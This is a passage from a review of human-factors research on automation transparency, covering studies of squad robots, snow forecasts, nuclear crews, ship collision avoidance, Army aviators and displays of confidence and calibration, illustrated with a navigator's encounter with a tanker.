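Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory tested situation awareness more directly than the experiments on plans and routes, which measured decisions. They used a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, divided 45 students into three groups of 15. One group saw icons for the robot's current resources, such as its battery and communications. The second group's display also marked areas that could help or endanger the robot, such as rough terrain or zones of possible shelling. The third group also saw the robot's forecast of how much of each resource it would have left at the end, with uncertain areas drawn more faintly. The students watched six scenarios and answered questions about the robot during each.

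The report's abstract states that the questions revealed no significant differences between the groups, but the full results include an exception. On four questions that all the groups could answer from their displays, the groups' combined results differed significantly (p = 0.014), although no comparison between two groups was significant. Their average scores were 78, 78 and 76 per cent. The students with only status icons did best at remembering which resources were in good condition, and those who also saw the marked areas did best at remembering which had last fallen. At most, the additional information shifted the students' attention between topics, without a general gain in awareness. Workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

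The researchers left out the questions with the largest differences between groups. When asked why a resource had fallen, the group with only status icons scored 31 per cent, compared with 86 and 79 per cent for the other two. That group's display did not contain the answer, so the researchers considered the comparison unfair. Excluding these questions is reasonable when judging whether a display improves understanding of information that everyone has. But a navigator who can't find out why the ship is turning has worse awareness than one who can, so the excluded difference still shows a benefit of the fuller display, though an unsurprising one.

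This experiment was also a poor test of projection. Its eight questions covered the robot's present state, what had happened so far and why, but not what would happen next, so a display of predicted resources had little chance of raising the scores. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment was also likely to miss all but very large differences.

A later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues partly corrected both weaknesses. Each participant used all four versions of the display, which reduces the effect of differences between people, and the questions covered all three levels of awareness. Adding projections to a display that already showed the robot's reasons helped participants understand its reasoning and predict its future state. The effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for roughly 6 per cent of the variation in understanding. Adding uncertainty to the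 display produced no further gain.

In this experiment, adding the robot's main reason (level 2 information) to a display of its status made no significant difference to how well participants understood its reasoning (level 2 awareness), but adding the predicted outcome did. People may infer the reason from the predicted outcome. For example, a navigator who sees that a left turn would take the ship across the tanker's bow hardly needs a separate explanation of why the system turned right. The one-to-one match between the model's levels and Endsley's is a convenient way to organise a screen, but designers should not expect each type of information to improve only the corresponding type of awareness.

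Workload ratings in this experiment did not differ between the displays, but ratings may not capture all the demands on a user's attention. In one squad robot experiment in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, participants looked at the display for longer when it contained more information. A soldier or navigator who looks at a display for longer has less time to watch the surroundings.

### Raw data behind a snow forecast

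Another way to make a system transparent is to show the data it used. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) tested this in two online experiments at Colorado State University, analysing results from 202 students in one and 161 in the other. The students advised an imaginary school, which was to close if at least six inches of snow fell. An automated forecaster predicted the snowfall, and following its predictions led to the right decision either 70 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Each student made 10 decisions with the forecast alone and 10 with the forecast and raw data. The raw data were signs for temperature, humidity and air pressure, and a map of the storm, the school and the wind.

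In the first experiment, the data always matched the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, as would happen if the weather were hard to predict. In the second, the data matched the snow that later fell, so a student could in principle spot a wrong forecast, as would happen if the data were sound but the software had miscalculated.

| | Data matched the forecast | Data matched the actual snowfall |
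|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fell | No significant change |
| Following the forecast | No significant change | Fell |
| Trust before each decision | Rose | Rose |
| Trust at the end | No significant change | Rose |

In each experiment, about 80 per cent of the students preferred the forecast that came with the data, and most thought it was more accurate, although both forecasts were equally accurate. The data did not improve the students' own accuracy in either experiment. Those who had the 90 per cent reliable forecaster would have done better by always following it.

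The fall in accuracy in the first experiment is hard to attribute to the raw data, because the forecasts shown with raw data used a different list of snowfall amounts from those shown without it. Students were especially reluctant to follow a forecast of exactly six inches. Three of the four six-inch forecasts shown with raw data were right, compared with one of the three shown without it. Overruling a six-inch forecast was therefore more often a mistake when students had the data, regardless of how the data affected their judgement. Students followed the two kinds of forecast about equally often but made more mistakes when they had the data, which fits this explanation. The second experiment apparently used the same lists, so comparing the two experiments avoids most of the problem. Students were somewhat more accurate when the data could reveal errors, but the difference was not statistically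 significant (p = 0.07).

The data were also difficult to use. Two warning signs could mean anything from four to six inches, a range in which schools could be open or closed, and nobody told the students how to convert signs into inches. Several students found the display confusing, according to Short. These experiments are therefore better evidence about badly explained data than about raw data in general. A navigator, unlike these students, has been trained to read the raw radar picture.

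### Three syntheses and their disagreement

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed experiments published between 2000 and early 2021 in safety-critical fields. They could not calculate an average effect because the experiments reported their statistics too unevenly, so they counted results and grouped them by the operator's task:

- In six experiments, participants judged the system's proposals. Three of them found that transparency improved both the acceptance of right proposals and the rejection of wrong ones, and none found a change in workload. Results for speed were mixed, with two finding faster responses, one slower and one no difference.
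- Five had participants supervise a system and step in when necessary. Awareness and performance mostly improved or stayed the same, and workload tended to fall. The main exception was a nuclear control room test in which the extra information appeared on separate screens.
- In the remaining six, participants only monitored the system. The results were unclear, partly because only one of the six measured performance.

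The authors conclude that transparency is promising for the first two kinds of task. But counting experiments gives a small, weak one the same weight as a large one, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Several of the experiments were also closely related (three used the same squad robot), so the 17 experiments provide less independent evidence than 17 unrelated ones would.

Sargent, Walters and Wickens published a meta-analysis in 2023 that does calculate averages. Short gives its effect sizes, separating routine operation from cases in which the automation failed:

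| Effect of more transparency on | Overall | Routine operation | Automation failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Effect sizes of this kind are usually measured in standard deviations. If this one is, an average operator with the more transparent display makes fewer errors than about 84 per cent of operators without it, which is a very large benefit. The benefit is less than half as large when the automation fails, which is when operators most need help. Transparency also increased dependence most when the automation failed. That would normally suggest overreliance, but errors fell as well. Operators may have relied on the information in the display to work out what had gone wrong, but an average is not enough to establish that.

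Bhaskara was more cautious in an older review of only five studies, including those by Mercado, Stowers, Selkowitz and their colleagues and the RoboLeader experiments. Showing operators the system's reasons tended to improve performance, but adding predictions or uncertainty did not reliably improve it further, and the screen with the most information did not always produce the best result. The main exception came from Mercado and colleagues, who found that operators were better at rejecting wrong recommendations when the display also showed uncertainty.

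The conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because "transparency" covers very different additions to a screen. Decisions improved when Mercado and colleagues gave students accurate information that could expose a bad plan, but not when Short gave students data that repeated the forecast's mistake. Wright and colleagues found that showing a reason helped, but that adding a detail that was hard to interpret removed the benefit. An average of experiments like these depends on how many of each kind it includes. The large average benefit that Sargent and colleagues found is therefore compatible with Bhaskara's caution, and a designer could not use it to predict the effect of a particular screen.

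The size of the effect also depends on which outcome is measured. A display can improve accuracy while slowing decisions, as in the experiment by Stowers and colleagues, so a meta-analysis that combines accuracy with speed may find a smaller effect than one that counts only errors. Trust is not a substitute for either measure, since it rose in both of Short's experiments, at least before each decision, without any gain in accuracy. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which reports two studies based on the SAT model, found that greater transparency improved performance but that trust stopped rising once the display included uncertainty, which is desirable if the uncertainty is real.

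The participants are another reason for caution about the favourable results. Of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, 12 used people who were not experts in the task, mostly students. Only four used experts, and two of those counted ordinary car drivers as experts. A list of the relevant factors may teach a lot to a student who has never planned a mission, but distract an experienced navigator who already knows which ship has to give way. Experts could also gain more from some information because they know how to use it. For example, a warning that the radar has trouble detecting small wooden boats would probably be more useful to a navigator than to a student.

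Finally, the benefit of transparency depends on how often the system is wrong. In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2024), which Short describes, the advice participants received on missions for unmanned vehicles was right either 65 or 90 per cent of the time. Greater transparency improved their accuracy with the less reliable advice but not with the more reliable advice. Part of the reason is that someone who always follows advice that is right 90 per cent of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from a better display.

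A collision-avoidance system would have to be far more reliable than either. If it is right in 999 encounters out of 1,000, a display that lets the navigator catch every error raises overall accuracy from 99.9 to 100 per cent. An experiment that averages all the decisions would find practically no effect, even though the display might prevent a collision. To measure the benefit, researchers have to score the system's errors separately and include errors like the missing fishing boat, where the reasons and projections on the screen are as wrong as the recommendation.

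## Where to put the information, how much to show, and when

Extra information about an AI system can save an operator the work of figuring out what the system is doing, but reading it takes attention. Which effect is larger depends on how much information there is, where it appears and how busy the operator is when it arrives.

Suppose the collision-avoidance system predicts that a tanker will pass at 1.1 miles. The designer can show this distance beside the tanker on the electronic chart, where the navigator is already looking, or in a list on a second screen. To use the list, the navigator has to look away from the chart, find the right row and match it to a ship. If that takes three seconds and the navigator does it six times a minute, it takes 18 seconds of that minute. If the second screen also flashes whenever a new entry appears, the navigator will glance at it even when the entry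 is unimportant.

Both effects appear in the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed. In one experiment, people supervised a robot on a track and put it back when it strayed (Guznov et al., 2020). The robot sent messages about what it had detected and how it was turning. When the messages also gave the purpose of each turn, such as avoiding a collision, workload ratings rose, but awareness and performance did not improve. Most of the rise was in ratings of physical demand, and the researchers suspect that participants counted the extra reading as physical effort. In two related experiments, operators of unmanned aircraft saw a drawing of each aircraft's past, present or projected flight path. Their awareness improved and their workload ratings fell. A drawn path takes less reading than a sentence, which may explain part of the difference.

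### Beside the pump or on a separate screen

The most realistic evidence on placement comes from the nuclear industry. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in which licensed crews ran a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the operation of an entire nuclear power plant.

The first two experiments concerned automation that controls individual parts of the plant. An interlock can prevent a pump from starting while a valve is closed, and a controller can hold the water in a tank at a set level. These devices act on their own, so operators can see a pump stop without knowing that the automation stopped it. The more transparent displays showed this automatic activity next to the component it affected. Crews also had separate displays that showed controllers and automatic programs in detail, and received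 spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing.

In the third experiment, the automation ran the whole procedure for starting up a cold plant. The crews monitored it and stepped in when it was interrupted. With the less transparent interface, they had to work out its progress from the plant's process readings. The more transparent interface kept those readings and added separate automation displays that showed which part of the sequence was running, any alerts, the actions still to come, and a record of past and current activity.

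| Effect of greater transparency | Automation of components (first two experiments) | Automation of the start-up procedure (third experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to disturbances | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detection of deviations in the plant | Better | Worse |
| Completion of the task | Better | No difference |
| Workload ratings | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Higher in the second experiment only | No difference |

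The first two experiments measured awareness with SART, so the gain in the second may partly reflect greater confidence. The content of the spoken messages may also explain why only the second experiment found a gain. In the first, the system reported what equipment had failed, while in the second, awareness ratings rose when the messages also stated why.

The third experiment is more troubling because crews with more information noticed fewer deviations in the plant. They also checked information about the system less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews may not have had the capacity to monitor the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant.

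Less checking is not always a bad sign. In another experiment in the same review, airline pilots evaluated a system's proposals for diverting aircraft to other landing sites, and verified them less when the system was more transparent. This may have just saved time, if the display already answered the questions the pilots would have looked into. In the nuclear experiment, however, detection of deviations dropped along with checking, so the crews probably lost something useful.

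The experiments can't establish that information belongs beside the component and not on a separate screen, because other things changed too. Between the second and the third, the automation changed from small devices to a procedure for the whole plant, the crew's job changed from operating to supervising, and the experimenters changed how they measured awareness. The first two experiments also included some dedicated displays. Skraaning and Jamieson think transparency helps with components, but they advise caution in extending the principle to automation that acts more like an agent. To separate the effect of where the information appears from the effect of the type of automation, an experimenter would have to keep the start-up automation the same and show identical information about it either on the normal plant displays or on separate ones.

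The two explanations may also be connected, because a device that controls one pump has an obvious place on a diagram of the plant and a procedure involving dozens of components does not. Similarly, on the ship, a lost track, a planned turn and a predicted passing distance all have a position on the chart, but the weight the system gives to fuel consumption does not, so it tends to end up in a side panel. A designer who wants to keep the navigator's eyes on the chart can show the effect of that weight instead, for example by drawing the longer route that the system rejected.

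### Reasons on the ship's bridge

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) report an experiment that closely resembles the navigator's case. They showed 34 navigators 16 traffic situations of varying complexity and asked them to interpret the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they revealed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

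The researchers had designed the displays around navigators' work. They first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information collision avoidance requires, then developed the interface in workshops with five, as van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes. The experiment therefore avoids two weaknesses of much earlier research, which often tested students on displays for work they had never done.

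Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. But when the display showed the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand its decisions and planned actions. A task can take longer without feeling harder, so this delay would not have been apparent from workload ratings alone.

Complex traffic increased workload and slowed comprehension at every level of transparency. It also reduced awareness, except that a more transparent display cancelled out its effect on level 2 awareness, which here meant understanding the system's reasoning. Showing the system's reasons is therefore especially valuable in crowded waters, though the navigator may also have the least time to read them there. The researchers caution developers about applying their results to time-critical work.

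Some of the gain in awareness is to be expected, because a display that contains the system's reasoning makes questions about that reasoning easier to answer. The task also consisted of interpreting the system's output, so the experiment could measure how long the information took to understand but provided little evidence of what the navigators would have missed outside the window in the meantime. The nuclear crews had a whole plant to look after, and the additional displays seem to have made them miss things elsewhere in it.

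### Army aviators and the extra panel

A busier task might therefore produce a less favourable result, and Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) report one in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours did four jobs at once on a desktop simulator: putting out warning lights, retuning radios when they heard their call sign, keeping a drifting circle on a target and balancing the fuel in two tanks. Software that could do any of these jobs estimated the aviator's workload from the tasks in progress, and took over a job or handed one back when the estimate crossed a threshold. The software was deliberately designed to score only about 80 per cent on most jobs, so handing over everything was not always the best choice.

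Each aviator did four 10-minute runs, one for each combination of display (opaque or transparent) and handover (voluntary or forced). The opaque display had only the switches for turning automation on and off. The transparent display added a panel with the estimated workload and the thresholds that would trigger a handover. In voluntary handovers, a switch changed colour to suggest a change and the aviator decided whether to make it. In forced handovers, the software made the change and the aviator could not reverse it.

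The researchers conclude that transparent displays increased workload and reduced awareness. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handovers as the default in Army aviation. However, the averages in their own report contradict much of this conclusion:

| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
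| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| SAGAT comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| SAGAT projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Rate of return glances to the circle | 4.08 | 3.19 | 3.05 | 2.82 |

Workload ratings hardly differed. Multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score, which the researchers count as signs of low workload, were both better with the transparent display. A reversed sign probably explains why the researchers still concluded that transparency increased workload. They multiplied the performance scores by minus one so that higher numbers would always mean more workload, but then seem to have interpreted the results as if higher numbers still meant better performance. (The table above gives the scores without the minus sign.) Averaged over the two kinds of handover, the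 projection score was more than twice as high with the transparent display, although the researchers state that opaque displays improved projection. The weights in their statistical model agree with the averages. Unless the averages are wrong, the experiment does not show that transparency increased workload.

The study does provide some evidence that the extra panel took some of the aviators' attention. With the transparent display, they looked back at the circle and the fuel tanks less often. Comprehension also fell, mostly when handovers were forced. So the panel seems to have helped aviators predict what would happen next but made them somewhat worse at understanding the current situation. The panel also let them adjust how the software made its decisions, so some of these effects may come from the extra controls rather than the extra information.

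The results for handovers are clearer. Averaged over both displays, comprehension was 0.84 with voluntary handovers and 0.64 with forced ones. One comprehension question asked which jobs the software had taken over during the last round, and an aviator who had chosen to hand them over would remember them more easily. Knowing what the software has taken over helps anyone supervising automation. Similarly, a navigator who confirms each turn will probably have a better idea of what the system is doing than one who is only notified. But perception scores were slightly lower with voluntary handovers (0.56 against 0.64), perhaps because deciding on each suggestion took attention away from the instruments.

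Vogl and colleagues also found that aviators spent less time watching the fuel task while the software was running it if they had agreed to the handover. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-founded trust, but it could equally be a warning sign, because software that scores about 80 per cent needs watching. The aviators' own ratings of trust did not differ significantly.

The experiment had 24 participants and used a desktop simulator, so it can't settle what belongs in a cockpit. It supports asking pilots before handing over control more strongly than hiding the automation's state from them.

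### When seeing the model's workings hides its mistakes

People can also miss an error because they are studying accurate information about the model. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in total (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2021). The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some saw only the facts about the apartment and the model's prediction. Others saw a "clear" version that also showed how much each feature, such as an extra bathroom, added to or took off the price. The models used either two features or eight but were otherwise equivalent.

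Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model understood it and better predicted its price for a new apartment, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. These mistakes occurred for apartments that everyone could see were odd, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high.

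The researchers attribute this to information overload, since people who were busy with the model's arithmetic paid less attention to the apartment. Alternatively, visible arithmetic may make a prediction more convincing. In a further experiment, the researchers pointed out the unusual features to some participants, and the disadvantage of the clear model disappeared. That fits overload better, because pointing out those features would not make the arithmetic less convincing.

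Mercado and colleagues' students rejected more bad plans when they saw the system's reasons, which contained the evidence against those plans. In the apartment experiments, the evidence was in the inputs, and participants had to divide their attention between the inputs and the model's workings. This difference could explain why the results seem to conflict. A designer can therefore ask where an operator would find signs of a mistake, and whether extra information would draw attention towards them or away from them.

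Suppose a tracking error makes the tanker's speed jump from 12 knots to 30, and the system plans a turn based on that speed. A panel showing how the system balances distance, delay and fuel would be accurate, but a navigator who studies it might overlook the impossible speed. Highlighting the speed would be more useful and take less space. Highlighting only works for errors that show up in the data, so it would not reveal the missing fishing boat. The effect could also be larger or smaller at sea, because a navigator on watch differs from people estimating apartment prices online with no training and nothing else to do.

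People also differ in how much they can take in. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), a study from the University of Western Australia, participants received automated advice on which unmanned vehicle to choose for each mission, with no, medium or high transparency. The researchers also assessed participants' attention control, which is roughly the ability to keep attention on what matters and ignore the rest. Greater transparency helped people with higher attention control use the advice more accurately, but did not benefit those with lower attention control.

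An average over all participants would hide this. If half of a crew gained 10 percentage points from a display and the other half gained nothing, a trial would report an average gain of five points, although no one gained that amount. The researchers suggest that the finding may matter for selecting and training operators as well as for designing displays. It does not imply that a different display would help people with lower attention control, so it is less clear what a designer should do for them. Attention control may also be correlated with other abilities or with motivation, which the experimenters could not assign at random. Because the study compared different people, it does not show whether the same navigator would lose the benefit at four in the morning. That seems plausible, and it would matter more to a shipping company than a difference between individuals.

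### Before, during and after the encounter

Much of the attention problem comes from making people read while they work, but designers can give them some information beforehand. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, used a simplified ship collision-avoidance task with an imperfect decision aid. In their first experiment, some participants read in the instructions which attributes of the task the aid used for its recommendations, so the explanation took no time from the task itself. Those participants followed the aid more and performed better. Since the aid was sometimes wrong, they could also have followed more bad advice, but their better performance suggests that following the aid more was worthwhile on balance.

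This kind of preparation can help with mistakes that no explanation from the system would reveal. A navigator who learns before the voyage that the system relies on radar and AIS can work out that it may miss a small wooden boat without a transponder.

Other information has to be on the screen all the time, above all facts that operators would not think to ask for, such as the current mode, whether the position data are valid and which vessels the system is tracking. Operators may still miss a change in what is permanently displayed, as the crew of the Royal Majesty missed the letters DR. A change has to be prominent when it matters and unobtrusive otherwise, which is easier if only a few items are permanent.

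A designer might instead stagger the information, showing the planned turn and the predicted passing distance first and the reasons a few seconds later. The ship experiment indirectly supports this, because displaying the system's reasoning slowed the navigators' understanding of its plan. But the researchers compared different amounts of information, not different orders, so the benefit of staggering is still a guess. Staggering also carries the risk that a navigator who has already accepted the turn may skip the reasons or read them only for confirmation. It makes most sense when the tanker is 10 miles away and the navigator still has time to reconsider.

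Letting operators ask for details avoids burdening those who don't want them. Vogl and colleagues recommend transparency on demand for high-pressure flying, but their experiment did not include it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes a related arrangement, called "adaptable", in which operators choose the level of transparency themselves. The weakness of both is that operators have to know when they need more information. The officers of the Royal Majesty could have walked over to the GPS receiver and checked its status at any time, but they saw no reason to. Asking also takes effort, so operators are likely to ask less when they are busy, which is often when the details matter most.

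A sensible compromise is for the system to announce anything unusual unprompted, and to give the full explanation when the operator presses a button. For instance, a mark on the chart could show the navigator that the tanker's track has become unreliable, and pressing it would bring up the conflicting radar and AIS positions. Software could also decide what to show and when, based on an estimate of how busy the operator is. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) proposes an untested framework for doing this on autonomous ships.

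The opposite approach is to leave some automation out of sight. In several branches of engineering, "transparent" describes a system that its users don't notice. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, consider letting fail-safe automation run invisibly in the background, which would free up operators' capacity for other work. They also describe a case where hidden automation was not fail-safe, the Boeing 737 MAX. Its developers designed an automatic function called MCAS to work without pilots noticing it. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

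An interface can keep an automated system's routine activity in the background as long as it shows failures clearly. A navigator doesn't need a message every time the autopilot corrects for a gust of wind, because the correction is small and the compass shows the result. But the autopilot can do serious harm if its position data are wrong, so that fault needs a prominent alarm even if it occurs only once in three years.

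After an event, people have time for details that would have overloaded them earlier. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish two requirements for highly automated plants. Operators must be able to understand and predict the automation's behaviour, and plant owners and regulators must be able to trace how and why a failure occurred, to prevent another. Tracing a failure requires a complete record, most of which nobody needs to see during operation.

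The record can also help the operator. A replay of the tanker encounter could show the system's list of vessels next to the radar picture and the navigator's own report. The navigator would see that the fishing boat had never been on the list, and would know to look for such boats on the next watch. The National Academies committee expected explanations in fast work to help mainly through this kind of later review. To test this, experimenters would have to bring operators back for further encounters and see whether they caught more of the system's mistakes. Most of the experiments described here instead measured a display's effects while it was on the screen.

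## Showing how sure the system is and where it fails

A navigator who knows that the collision-avoidance system can miss small wooden boats still has to decide how much to rely on it in each encounter. Information about the system's uncertainty can help, but if the screen shows only "90% confident" beside a recommended turn, the navigator can't tell what the uncertainty is about.

### Four sources of uncertainty

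The National Academies use a 2012 model by Endsley and Jones that distinguishes four sources of uncertainty. The data may be missing, late, noisy or contradictory, or may come from an unreliable sensor. The system may interpret good data wrongly when it combines or classifies them. Its projection may be wrong because another ship does something unexpected. The chosen action may not have the desired outcome. The table gives an example of each source, using invented numbers.

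| Source | In the encounter with the tanker | A possible display |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The last AIS report is 40 seconds old, and the radar position differs from it by 0.2 miles | Both positions on the chart, with the age of the report |
| Interpretation | A faint echo behind the tanker could be a boat or a wave | The label "possible vessel" |
| Projection | The tanker may slow down or turn | A shaded area that widens along its predicted path, or a passing distance of 0.8 to 1.4 miles |
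| Outcome of the action | A turn of 20 degrees may not be enough | "90% chance of passing at least 1 mile apart" |

The source of the uncertainty affects what the navigator should do. Contradictory positions are a reason to take a bearing by eye, and a faint echo is a reason to use binoculars. If the uncertainty is about the tanker's next move, better data won't remove it, but a wider turn leaves room for it. The navigator can't tell from one overall confidence figure which of these to do.

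Each format has a weakness. A number looks precise but is ambiguous unless the interface shows what it measures, since "90%" could be the chance that a turn is safe or the chance that it is the best turn available. A range is in units the navigator already uses, but its meaning depends on how often the true value falls outside it, which is one time in 20 for a 95% range. A shaded area has the same problem, and its edge can look like a firm boundary. Verbal labels are quick to read, but people may disagree about what "fairly confident" means.

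### Calibration and the decision to check

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90 per cent of the recommendations it marks as 90 per cent certain are right. To test this, an evaluator groups past recommendations by their stated confidence and works out the share that were right in each group.

Calibration matters because operators use confidence to decide what to check. Suppose a check costs the navigator 3 units of time and effort and always reveals an error, while an undetected error costs 50. If the system is right with probability p, skipping the check loses (1 − p) × 50 on average. Checking therefore pays when

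(1 − p) × 50 > 3

which is when p is below 94 per cent. At a displayed confidence of 95 per cent, the expected loss is 2.5 units, so the navigator sensibly skips the check. But if the system is right only 75 per cent of the time when it displays 95, the true expected loss is 12.5. Over 100 such encounters, skipping every check would cost 1,250 units and making every check would cost 300. The navigator has reasoned correctly from a wrong number.

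Displaying too little confidence also causes losses. If the system displays 90 per cent confidence but is right 99 per cent of the time, the navigator gives up 3 units to avoid an expected loss of 0.5.

Real checks also miss some errors. A check that catches only half of them is worth making only when p is below 88 per cent. A useful check also needs another source of information, because rereading the system's list of vessels would not reveal the missing fishing boat, however low the displayed confidence.

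A confidence figure helps a navigator choose which recommendations to check only if it is higher when the system is right than when it is wrong. This property is called discrimination, and a system can be calibrated without it. For example, a system that displays 80 per cent in every encounter and is right in 80 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its figure doesn't show which recommendations are more likely to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured calibration and discrimination separately for a language model that placed pieces in a puzzle. The model's raw probabilities were too high, and rescaling them narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

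A system's displayed confidence can also be accurate on average but much too high in one setting. Suppose it displays 95 per cent confidence in every encounter, with nine-tenths of encounters in open water and the rest near harbours. If it is right about 97 per cent of the time in open water and 75 per cent near harbours, it is right about 95 per cent of the time overall. An evaluator who pooled the results would find no fault, and the navigator would skip checks near harbours, where they are most useful.

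Experience at sea is unlikely to correct the navigator's impression quickly. If the system displays 99 per cent but is right only 95 per cent of the time, it has about an 8 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 50 encounters. Manufacturers therefore have to measure calibration with far more cases than one navigator will see, and separately for the conditions that matter.

### Labels that changed decisions but not accuracy

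Even calibrated confidence may not improve decisions. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested this with 131 students, who chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. For 67 of the students, it also labelled each recommendation "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told these students that "highly" confident advice was right 90 per cent of the time and "somewhat" confident advice 60 per cent, and both figures were accurate.

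Every student completed half the missions with a simple display of how the adviser weighted each factor, such as fuel consumption. In the other half, a fuller display also showed the adviser's calculations and projected results. If the adviser had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the chart.

The averages come from Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft. (One of their tables swaps the acceptance rates for the two displays, which appear here in the right order.)

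| | Students accept right advice | Students reject wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Simple display | 86% | 72% |
| Fuller display | 91% | 73% |
| No confidence labels | 88% | 73% |
| Confidence labels | 89% | 72% |
| Labelled missions marked "highly confident" | 91% | 64% |
| Labelled missions marked "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% |

The fuller display helped students tell right advice from wrong, mostly because they accepted more of the right advice. They also decided faster and rated their workload lower. The labels had no overall effect on any outcome, although students clearly used them. When the adviser was only somewhat confident, students accepted less advice, both right and wrong, and were no better at telling which advice was wrong. They also took longer and reported more workload.

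The researchers think the labels had no net effect because the two kinds of mission were equally common and the labels' effects on them roughly cancelled out. The fuller display could show where a calculation had gone wrong, while a label only indicated that something might have gone wrong. They had expected a low-confidence label to prompt closer study of the fuller display, but the two together worked no better than the display alone.

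The labels also could not have helped much. In training, the students who would later see labels chose the right vehicle without advice 82 per cent of the time. If they had always followed highly confident advice and otherwise decided alone with the same accuracy, they would have been right in about 86 missions out of 100. They were right in about 85, compared with 84 for students without labels.

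In an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft discuss, pilots had to respond to ice on their aircraft. Those who saw the decision aid's current confidence followed wrong advice less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. But when the aid showed low confidence, it was right only 25 per cent of the time, so rejecting its advice was usually correct. Some pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, including when it was right. In the vehicle experiment, even the less confident advice was right more often than not, so automatically rejecting it would have made the students perform worse.

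A confidence display is therefore most useful when its values fall on both sides of the point where the operator should act differently. With the figures in the checking example, a navigator should check any recommendation marked below 94 per cent, so distinguishing 60 per cent from 90 would not change what the navigator does.

### A percentage beside the recommended turn

Pharmer and colleagues tested numerical confidence in their second experiment on ship collision avoidance. Two groups, 56 students in all, received the same advice on which way to turn, but only one group saw the system's confidence in that advice as a percentage. That group followed 75 per cent of the recommended turns and the other group 72 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in trust or in how far from the other ship they passed. The group that saw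 the percentage followed wrong advice somewhat more often (61 against 51 per cent). That difference could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out that showing the percentage made students more likely to follow wrong advice.

Pharmer and colleagues call the confidence measure valid because it fell as the encounters became harder and the errors more frequent. It was not well calibrated, however:

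| Displayed confidence | Recommended turns | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
| 65 to 69% | 12 | 59% |
| 70 to 74% | 11 | 73% |
| 75 to 80% | 9 | 100% |

The displayed figures covered a range of 15 percentage points, while the true rates covered 41. A student who took 78 per cent literally would have expected about one error in five, but there were none. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against well-calibrated percentages. Across both groups, students followed 64 per cent of the advice in harder encounters and 81 per cent in the easiest. The researchers think the students had learned from feedback that the aid made more mistakes in harder encounters, in which case the percentage may have added little.

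Pharmer and colleagues suggest showing the predicted passing distance for each possible turn instead of a confidence score. A navigator who sees 0.9 miles for a left turn and 1.0 for a right turn can tell that the choice is close and that either turn would be acceptable. A navigator who sees 65 per cent confidence in the right turn can tell only that the choice is close.

### Drivers who were looking elsewhere

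Results from automated driving are more favourable. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, put 34 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself through varying levels of fog for 20 minutes while they searched for targets on a tablet. Some also saw a display of an animated heartbeat, which rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as visibility fell from about 1,000 metres to 90. The display flashed red whenever the rate increased. The automation failed once and asked the driver to take over, with seven seconds left to avoid a collision.

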